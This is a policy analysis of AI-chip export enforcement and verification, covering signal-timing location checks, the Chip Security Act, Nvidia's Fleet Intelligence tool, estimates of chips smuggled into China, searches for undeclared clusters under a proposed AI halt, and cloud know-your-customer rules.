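1. The operator rents servers, called landmarks, in known places. They should be close to the data centres that import many chips, and closest together near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks time signals to each other. Since the operator knows the true distances, this shows how far a signal usually travels in a given time on each region's networks.
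3. Chip owners adjust their firewalls, which would otherwise block the landmarks' messages.
4. The chip proves its identity with its key. Most AI chips cannot run the whole exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server passes the messages on, but only the AI chip can sign them.
5. Several landmarks each time about 20 replies and keep the fastest, because it is the one that congestion has distorted least.
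6. Each landmark converts its fastest time into a maximum distance. Together these distances define a region where the chip must be, and the calculation still works if someone has tampered with a few of the landmarks.
7. The operator repeats the measurements over hours or days, and checks any suspicious pattern against information about internet routes before anyone opens an investigation.

The second step narrows the search area but is less certain. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a reply after 10 milliseconds usually comes from much nearer than 1,500 km. The outline would set the maximum distance for each delay so that about 95% of the test measurements fall below it. A chip on an unusually direct private line might be farther away than this statistical limit, but it cannot be beyond the physical limit set by the speed of light. Officials could therefore use the statistical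 limit to pick out chips for a closer look, and rely on the physical limit when they need proof.

### Why a slow reply proves little

A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a nearby chip's reply can also be slow if congestion, an indirect route or a deliberate pause delays it. If the server in Singapore had waited 30 milliseconds for a reply, the chip might have been in Shenzhen, or in the next building behind an overloaded router.

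Officials cannot treat one slow reply as evidence of smuggling. In countries with less developed networks, an honest owner could fail the check many times because internet companies may send domestic traffic abroad and back. One fast reply is enough to clear a chip for that day. If a chip gives several slow replies in a row, officials have reason to question the owner and perhaps visit.

A smuggled chip will probably not reply, since its new owner has no reason to let the landmarks' messages through the firewall. The check is therefore useful against smugglers only if officials treat a missing reply as a failure and know who last had the chip. But chips also don't reply when they are broken, stored as spares or running at an offline site, so the outline would require owners to report resales and retirements. Even a perfect system would mostly produce a list of chips that officials cannot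 account for, and investigators would still have to find them.

The position of the landmarks matters because a server can only rule out places beyond the maximum distance. If a landmark is 150 km from the Chinese border, a reply has to arrive within one millisecond to prove that the chip is not in China, and network equipment may use up most of that time. The outline says the areas between Taiwan and China and between South and North Korea need especially dense coverage. Data centres near a border could also install antennas for digitally signed satellite signals, which are harder to fake than ordinary GPS.

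The calculation also depends on the reply coming from the chip itself. Suppose a smuggler leaves a computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. If only the chip has the key, the computer must forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the extra delay shows that the chip is not in Singapore. If the smuggler has copied the key, the computer can sign immediately, and the chip appears to still be in Singapore. Manufacturers therefore have to store the key where an owner cannot read it. One stolen key would hide one chip, but a design flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would make the checks worthless for every chip in that line.

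### Prototypes and Nvidia's software

Researchers have tested the method on ordinary computers. In 2022 Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, according to the technical outline. Peiyao Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States in 2024 using 450 landmarks. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median error of about 60 miles, and considers this precise enough to identify a chip's country with almost perfect accuracy. That is reasonable for a chip in Malaysia that might have gone to China, but too optimistic near a border, because half of all errors are larger than the median. CSET's best case is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is still too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

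A small team of data-centre security experts has also demonstrated the method on an H100, using servers rented from Google. This showed that an existing chip can take part without new hardware, but because the owner was willing, it is little evidence of how well the system would work with a dishonest one.

The cost appears modest. IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At 2025 prices, even the larger sum would buy only about 400 H100s.

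Nvidia already has a tool that can do some of this. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses data from the servers and signal delays to judge whether chips are at authorised locations. The tool was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make it compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia will also carry out physical checks at customers' sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

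Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if each counted as three H100-equivalents, they would be only about 2% of the world's stock at the start of 2026. Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, which models the requirement covers or what will happen to a company that refuses.

Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports, which work only with Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could extend such checks to older chips, and the Foundation for American Innovation expects that a standard firmware update would let Nvidia locate chips it has already exported. But someone running smuggled H100s in China would not install the update, even if honest owners did. The tool is therefore likely to do more to prevent future diversion than to find chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

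### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the sponsors of the House version included Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and John Moolenaar. By February 2026 the bill had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*.

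The May 2025 version of the bill would require chips and computers in export classes 3A090 and 4A090 to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. If a chip repeatedly failed to respond from the approved country, that could count as such evidence, but a single slow response probably would not.

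Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, listed the mechanisms that could satisfy the law. They were periodic audits or inventories at the approved site, periodic certificates, signal checks through a trusted landmark server, and other mechanisms the Secretary of Commerce might accept. Only companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries could use certificates, and they would have to show that they kept continuous, secure control of the chips. This condition would exclude the shell companies that smugglers use.

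The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It extends the deadline from 180 days to one year and covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible when the bill becomes law. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. The bill also lets the department keep records of exported chips under section 6(c).

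Supporters and critics have argued about the deadline since the bill was introduced. Some critics called 180 days unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to write firmware at Intel, replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key. He says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the update would not take Nvidia much work. IAPS estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. One year therefore looks generous for a software check on chips that already have keys. Rehman considers it too long given how fast AI is advancing, and wants Commerce to act well before the deadline.

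Which methods Commerce accepts will probably matter more than the deadline. If it accepts only those that meet CSET's four criteria, exporters will have to use physical inspections or signal timing. If it accepts weaker methods, the law may add little more than paperwork. The bill still appeared to leave this open in early December. Faisal writes that it would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", and CSET found inventory software insufficiently secure.

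Congress had not yet passed the bill, which was part of the annual defence package. If the president signs the package in December 2026 with the one-year limit intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### The dispute over feasibility

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before Congress passed a law. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

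Representative Foster has given a different account, telling MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

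Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and his memory of a private conversation would be weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's announcement later that month makes his account more believable, because a company probably wouldn't require customers to use a location tool it considered unworkable. The association also speaks for other chipmakers, some of whose products may lack equivalent keys. The claim that the technology is untested is partly right. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the main methods as relatively mature, but nobody has yet used them on millions of AI chips whose owners may be trying to cheat.

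Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. This is a weak objection to the bill, which periodic checks would satisfy. The article also argues that location doesn't show who is using a chip or for what, since a chip in Singapore could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. That is correct, but a location check could still help catch a reseller who ships chips to Shenzhen.

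### Backdoors and foreign buyers

Nvidia's public reply to China's questions about the H20 addressed Washington as much as Beijing. The company warned that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into the chips, and said there was "no such thing as a ‘good’ secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

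Supporters of the bill answer that a location check needs neither access to the customer's data nor the power to stop the chip. The landmark sends a number and receives a signed reply, and this exchange provides neither. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also quotes a clause that says the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. The clause does not stop companies from adding one voluntarily, so it protects foreign buyers less than some supporters suggest.

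There is still some security risk, because owners would have to open their firewalls to the landmarks and new firmware can contain mistakes. A buyer might also reason that a manufacturer that can add location reports in one update could add something worse in the next. But that risk comes from Nvidia's control of its firmware, which it has with or without the bill.

The effect on sales is harder to judge. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like a tool of the US government. The CAIS Action Fund replies that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are, and that audits would be available for offline data centres. That may not reassure a wary buyer if BIS can inspect the results. However, Nvidia's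 new rule already makes location reports a condition of sale for foreign neoclouds, so the bill would add less to those customers' worries than it would have in 2025.

### From catching smugglers to convincing a rival state

A location check can be useful to an export official even if a very skilled opponent could defeat it. IAPS thinks that combining signal timing with a chip registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state opponents.

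Under an agreement to halt AI development, the party trying to fake a chip's location would be a state. It may own the data centre and the cables leading to it, and it can spend years in a laboratory trying to extract the chip's key. It also controls the territory where many of the landmarks would have to be. A rival that has had no access to the chip or the building would have little reason to trust a reply, even a correctly signed one.

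Nvidia creates the keys in its chips, so Chinese officials might suspect that Washington could obtain copies and use them to answer location checks in place of chips that had left an American site. American officials would have the same suspicion about Huawei's keys. A treaty would need a way for each side to witness how the other's manufacturers create and install keys.

Inspectors would also need far greater precision than export officials. A 50 km move within Malaysia rarely matters to an export official, but a government planning a breakout could move chips that far from a declared data centre to a secret one. Because no signal travels faster than light, proving that a chip is within 1 km of a server requires a reply in less than seven millionths of a second. Making a digital signature normally takes longer than that, so the chips would need special hardware. The server would also have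 to be inside or beside the data centre.

At that point the signal is only part of an inspection. Inspectors would have to install the landmark, seal it and return without much warning to check whether anyone had interfered with it or with the chips. Ansari argues that treaty hardware should follow the practice of nuclear inspectors and aim to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. This is more realistic because no tamper-resistant enclosure is likely to withstand a determined government forever.

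The technology could be developed before any treaty exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that investing in verification now could make later agreements easier by reducing their costs and the security concerns they raise. Export enforcement may fund some of that work, such as better key storage, and provide experience with false alarms. But export enforcement gives nobody a reason to put a landmark inside a data centre in Iowa, where Chinese inspectors would want one.

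## Finding chips that nobody has declared

A location check works only on registered chips, and anyone who wants to hide a cluster will leave its chips off the register.

Chips could be missing from a government's register for several reasons. Owners had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, before any government had a full register, and some have passed their chips on. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Smugglers have taken many more into China. A government could also run a secret data centre, or get chips from a factory whose output foreign inspectors cannot count.

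Scher and colleagues divide the search into two tasks. Each government first has to find the clusters on its own territory, including those run by small companies and individuals. Other governments then have to check that it did not overlook or hide any. The second task is harder because the police and power companies that could help are answerable to the government under suspicion.

### How many chips smugglers have taken into China

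In November 2025 Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that 100,000 to 1 million H100s had been smuggled into China. The most detailed estimate since then, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

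Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the second adjustment, it assumed that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips had been discovered, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a central estimate of 530,000.

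The second method starts with black-market sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied their likely number, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and got 700,000.

The market method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), whose researchers found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for whole servers and 400 for separate cards. These figures implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though the researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

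| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about sellers. If those assumptions are wrong, all three estimates are off.

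Customs data provide a separate check. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have to deceive Malaysian officials, but selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to lie. Other public records reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total.

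Because trading smuggled chips is legal in China, many of them are probably hidden only from the US government. If the Chinese government joined a halt in good faith, it could ask owners to declare their chips and offer compensation. American officials would still have trouble checking the declared total, since they have no reliable figure to compare it with.

### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution, over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers, shows that even a well-documented case can be uncertain. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). One of the three people charged in March 2026, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro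 contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to a front company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment says that most of these servers went to China but explicitly places only $510 million worth there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of them arrived. It estimates that the whole $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s because about half were the newer B200.

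A second case, which has not led to similar charges, involves the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing sales with an inventory showed that 50,000 chips were unaccounted for but not where they were, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none reached China.

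Smaller operations can still matter to a halt. Federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company in a case involving more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that court records from five prosecutions describe legitimate-looking companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. In each case, the manufacturer's sales records would identify the first buyer but perhaps no later ones.

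### Chips that China makes itself

American sales records do not cover Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of these chips' share of China's computing power. The known smuggling cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made by the end of 2025. That implies about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production, or nearly 1.9 million with the smuggled chips.

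Nvidia's H20s accounted for about 220,000 of the legal imports, which leaves at most about 1 million for Chinese chips, or just over half of the total. Epoch AI also reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, measured by the chips' rated performance. If that means Chinese chips made up at least half of the 1.2 million, they provided at least about a third of the total. Their share was probably between a third and a half, but the range widens to between a fifth and two thirds with Epoch AI's highest and lowest smuggling estimates.

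The share has probably risen since. In July 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) described a growing role for Huawei, Alibaba, Cambricon and Hygon in a market that Nvidia once dominated. Market share probably reflects recent purchases more than the total stock of installed chips.

Even the size of that stock is uncertain. Epoch AI's data on chip owners imply that Chinese companies had about 750,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, compared with the 1.2 million above. The two figures may not cover the same owners. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a third estimate, based mainly on customs and production data, that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. An inspector would therefore have no firm basis for calling a Chinese declaration of 1 million chips too low.

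Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's, but it is still large compared with the limits a halt would set. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped a thousand H100-equivalents about every 17 hours. Inspectors would need Huawei's sales records and a way to compare them with what its factories had made.

### How inspectors would search

Scher and colleagues would begin with sales records from the previous few years. Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei would provide them, as would server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Domestic officials would see the complete records, while foreign inspectors might check samples. Even a secret government programme probably bought its chips through a company that kept records.

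Satellite images can reveal sites missing from those records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Heat and power use are further clues. A government could bury the power lines, but satellite images would probably show the digging. It could also put chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter.

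People are another source. Electricians, cooling engineers and hardware sellers may know about a site missing from the register. Domestic police can question them freely, but foreign inspectors could probably hold only a few interviews as spot checks. Informants would be more useful to foreign inspectors than these interviews. The draft would forbid retaliation against informants, let them report anonymously and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues expect informants to come forward because governments would probably sign such an agreement only when many people feared AI. That is plausible, but a government could staff a secret site with loyal people, and a small site would need few of them.

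Inspectors eventually have to enter the building. Once the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection, the host government must admit them within 24 hours. During that time, officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country unless the Council changes the limit, so inspectors could not use them to search thousands of ordinary buildings.

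To find smaller clusters, governments could monitor the black market and chip repair shops, and have officials pose as buyers or sellers. They could also pay owners to move their chips into monitored buildings.

### Why large clusters are easier to find

The table combines Scher and colleagues' deadlines with the methods they rate very useful to foreign inspectors. The ratings are their judgements, since nobody has carried out a search like this.

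| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Start of monitoring | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections, informants |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections, informants |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, informants |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, informants |
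| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, informants |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion for the chips alone and draw more than 125 megawatts before networking and cooling. Observers can learn a lot about a site of this size, as Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows. It holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces it from land clearing in October 2023 to a first working building in June 2025. Analysts used the blurred motion of cooling fans and, in one case, cars parked outside to judge that buildings were operating. Huawei was not hiding the site, and an official ceremony marked the start of construction, but a site like it would be very difficult to disguise.

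A cluster of a thousand H100s draws a little over one megawatt, costs about $31 million and could fit in part of an ordinary building. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful for finding clusters of this size. Finding one would depend on a sales record that leads to the real buyer, or on someone who knows about the cluster and reports it.

A hundred H100s fit in thirteen standard servers, which an owner could keep in a back room. Scher and colleagues still rate sales records as very useful to foreign inspectors looking for undeclared chips, but only somewhat useful to domestic officials. The lower rating seems more realistic even for the inspectors, who would have less complete records than domestic officials and less freedom to follow them up.

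### The schedule for the search

The deadlines are roughly based on how long a cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which training is banned. On the first day, officials would go to every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and stop anyone from removing chips. Most of these sites could keep running under monitoring. By day 10, officials would have to find clusters with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, using server sellers' records, interviews with construction workers and visits to sites with unusual power use.

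Clusters above 100 would come under monitoring by day 100, and owners of those below 1,000 would have to move their chips to secured buildings. Officials would then spend the rest of two years looking for clusters of between 16 and 100. Article V requires owners to declare these within 120 days, so the extra time is for finding owners who did not.

Under the schedule, officials would have until day 10 to find a cluster of 9,000 chips, but such a cluster could complete a banned run in 31 hours and seven runs before the deadline. Without earlier monitoring, the first ten days would be the easiest time to cheat. To reduce this risk, Scher and colleagues would have governments monitor clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect.

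Scher and colleagues expect to cover most chips quickly because a few large sites hold most of them. They base this on a curve fitted to the known clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The curve is probably a good guide to commercial data centres, but it gives little information about clusters built to stay hidden.

### What public trackers find today

Epoch AI's public database of data centres covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. In September it had covered 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The best-documented public search therefore probably misses more than half of this computing power.

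The database is a poor test of what governments could find. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites in the United States that opened in 2024 or later, and it has no power to demand sales records or enter buildings. But it learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other public sources, which inspectors looking for a secret site would lack. It then uses satellite images to help confirm the location and estimate the capacity.

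A site with 10,000 chips may also be hard to spot. Ten thousand H100s need only about 13 megawatts before networking and cooling, and Epoch AI says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without distinctive features. Some Amazon buildings with no obvious cooling fans outside can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

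Scher and colleagues are probably right that a government could find most clusters of 10,000 chips, but it would need records and informants as well as satellites. Searching with satellites alone would be slow and expensive. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering all of China would cost over $140 million, and analysts would still have to decide which buildings to visit.

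### What a hidden cluster could do

Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100s and runs them at half their peak rate. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. If a rival becomes suspicious on the first day and asks for an explanation, the draft gives the government five days to provide one. Inspectors might then arrive a day after the Council approves a visit. By that time the cluster could have completed five banned runs of that size, while a cluster of 1,000 H100s would be about halfway through its first.

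Reaching the limit would break the agreement but would not by itself produce superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low. The greater danger is a cluster that stays hidden for a long time. In a year, 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly eight times the DeepSeek-R1 run. Developers had already trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so a model trained on this cluster with 2025 methods would probably resemble existing ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 80 times the DeepSeek-R1 run in a year.

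A halt could therefore probably survive one hidden cluster of 1,000 chips for a year or two if algorithms did not improve much. A cluster of 10,000 chips would leave far less margin. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 1,000 chips could do the work of 10,000 after about two years. Training a capable existing model further is also quicker than training a new one, and 10,000 chips could exceed the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training in under three hours.

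If inspectors found 99% of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the remaining 6,600 could still be enough for this. Many would probably be in small groups, since sellers described orders of 200 or 300 at a time. But a government could collect them in one building.

### Why export enforcement can tolerate leaks

A dominance plan depends on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. The five largest American owners had about 10.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By the estimates above, China had about 1.9 million, including smuggled chips, so the five companies led by about 5.6 to 1. Without smuggling, they would have led by about 8.8 to 1.

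If enforcement had stopped 90% of the smuggling, 66,000 chips would still have reached China and the ratio would have been 8.3 to 1. American officials would have gained most of the possible benefit. But if the same 66,000 chips were in one hidden cluster during a halt, they could complete a banned run in about four hours.

Chinese production shows the same difference. Epoch AI considered a case in which smugglers bring Huawei ten times the usable high-bandwidth memory that it can get within China in 2028, and Huawei still produces only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. An American strategist might accept that. But even at Nvidia's 2025 rate of production, 11% would be more than 300,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, and a halt could not allow even a fraction of that to go missing.

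Those who want to use the American lead for safety would still need better estimates of how many chips China has. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips implies that China has between 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total.

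## Identifying cloud customers and spotting large training runs

A company barred from buying AI chips can still rent them, and rented chips can pass every location check. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia. The data centre belonged to a third company, YTL. If the export papers named Johor, an inspector would have found the chips at their declared location.

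YTL would presumably have known how much electricity the chips drew, and Speedmatrix would presumably have known how many were running and for whom. An official who had only the chips' address would have known none of this. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are meant to fill this gap by requiring cloud providers to identify their customers and report some of them.

### How a provider checks a customer

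The idea of identifying cloud customers comes from banks, which must find out who is behind an account before opening it. Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a cloud provider for 2,000 H100s for 90 days. The provider records the company's name, address and means of payment, then asks who owns it. If the owner is another company, the provider follows the chain until it reaches people or an ultimate parent company, because American export rules often depend on where that parent has its headquarters.

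The provider then compares these names with BIS's lists of restricted companies and considers whether the order makes sense. A trading firm founded two months ago, with no engineers and no product, has no obvious use for 2,000 chips and is probably acting for someone else.

Once the rental begins, the provider watches for changes, such as a sudden request for more chips or log-ins from a country the customer never mentioned. If it must report large jobs, it also calculates how much computation the order allows. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each chip, 2,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, roughly sixteen times the size at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban a training run.

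Finally, the provider can refuse the order or end the rental in minutes, whereas a seller cannot easily take back a chip. In November 2026 Malaysia advised data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Such a list is easy to apply, but the people behind a listed company can register a new one, so a provider also has to check who owns its customers.

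### From research proposals to export rules

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such a scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government to set a threshold of computing power high enough to spare most customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers above that threshold. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), where they suggested that providers could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and help to enforce rules.

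American officials and members of Congress have since taken up parts of this, mostly to control exports.

| Measure | Who would act | What it covers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Identity of foreign customers, and some large training runs | Apparently still a proposal |
| Commerce proposal, September 2024 | American developers and cluster owners | Runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and very large clusters | Lost its basis in January 2025 |
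| BIS guidance, May 2025 | Exporters and cloud providers | Training for military or weapons purposes | Explained existing law |
| H200 export rule, January 2026 | Exporters to China | Buyers' KYC procedures and remote users | In force since 15 January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS | Remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | Cloud providers, if they choose | Suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |
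| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Exporters and foreign data centres | Large rentals to Chinese and some other companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The January 2024 proposal came closest to a general KYC rule. It would have required providers to verify every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. Providers apparently still had no such duty in June 2026, since members of Congress were then proposing to let them report suspicious customers voluntarily.

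The September 2024 proposal would have had American companies report to Commerce themselves, instead of depending on cloud providers. Each quarter, they would have reported any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months, and any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their peak eight-bit rate. It was closer to what a halt needs than the later export measures because it covered American developers. But its threshold was a hundred times MIRI's, and Commerce would have had to rely on developers' own reports. It was also based on the order that Trump revoked.

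In May 2025 BIS advised that exporters might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would train models for a Chinese company and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few cloud customers would disclose such a purpose, so the guidance probably did not affect most commercial rentals.

### Cloud conditions in the 2026 chip rules

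The rule that made H200 sales to China possible (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions on the chips' use as well as their sale. An exporter must describe the buyer's KYC procedures to BIS and list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including companies whose ultimate parent is based there. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 in China, so few buyers have probably had to meet these conditions.

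The same rule is stricter about Chinese companies' data centres abroad. BIS considers an H200 sale to a user in China case by case, but presumes it will refuse one to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia. Until November, that company could instead rent from a Malaysian provider, because BIS had reaffirmed in 2014 that cloud computing was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

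The November rule closes much of this gap by controlling the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to send chips to an overseas data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Exporters, foundries and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

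The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 758 H100s. BIS counts the chips at one data centre or across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them work as one. The rule also applies if a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The law firm adds that BIS made contestable claims about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal, which will worry companies that relied on the agency's old advice.

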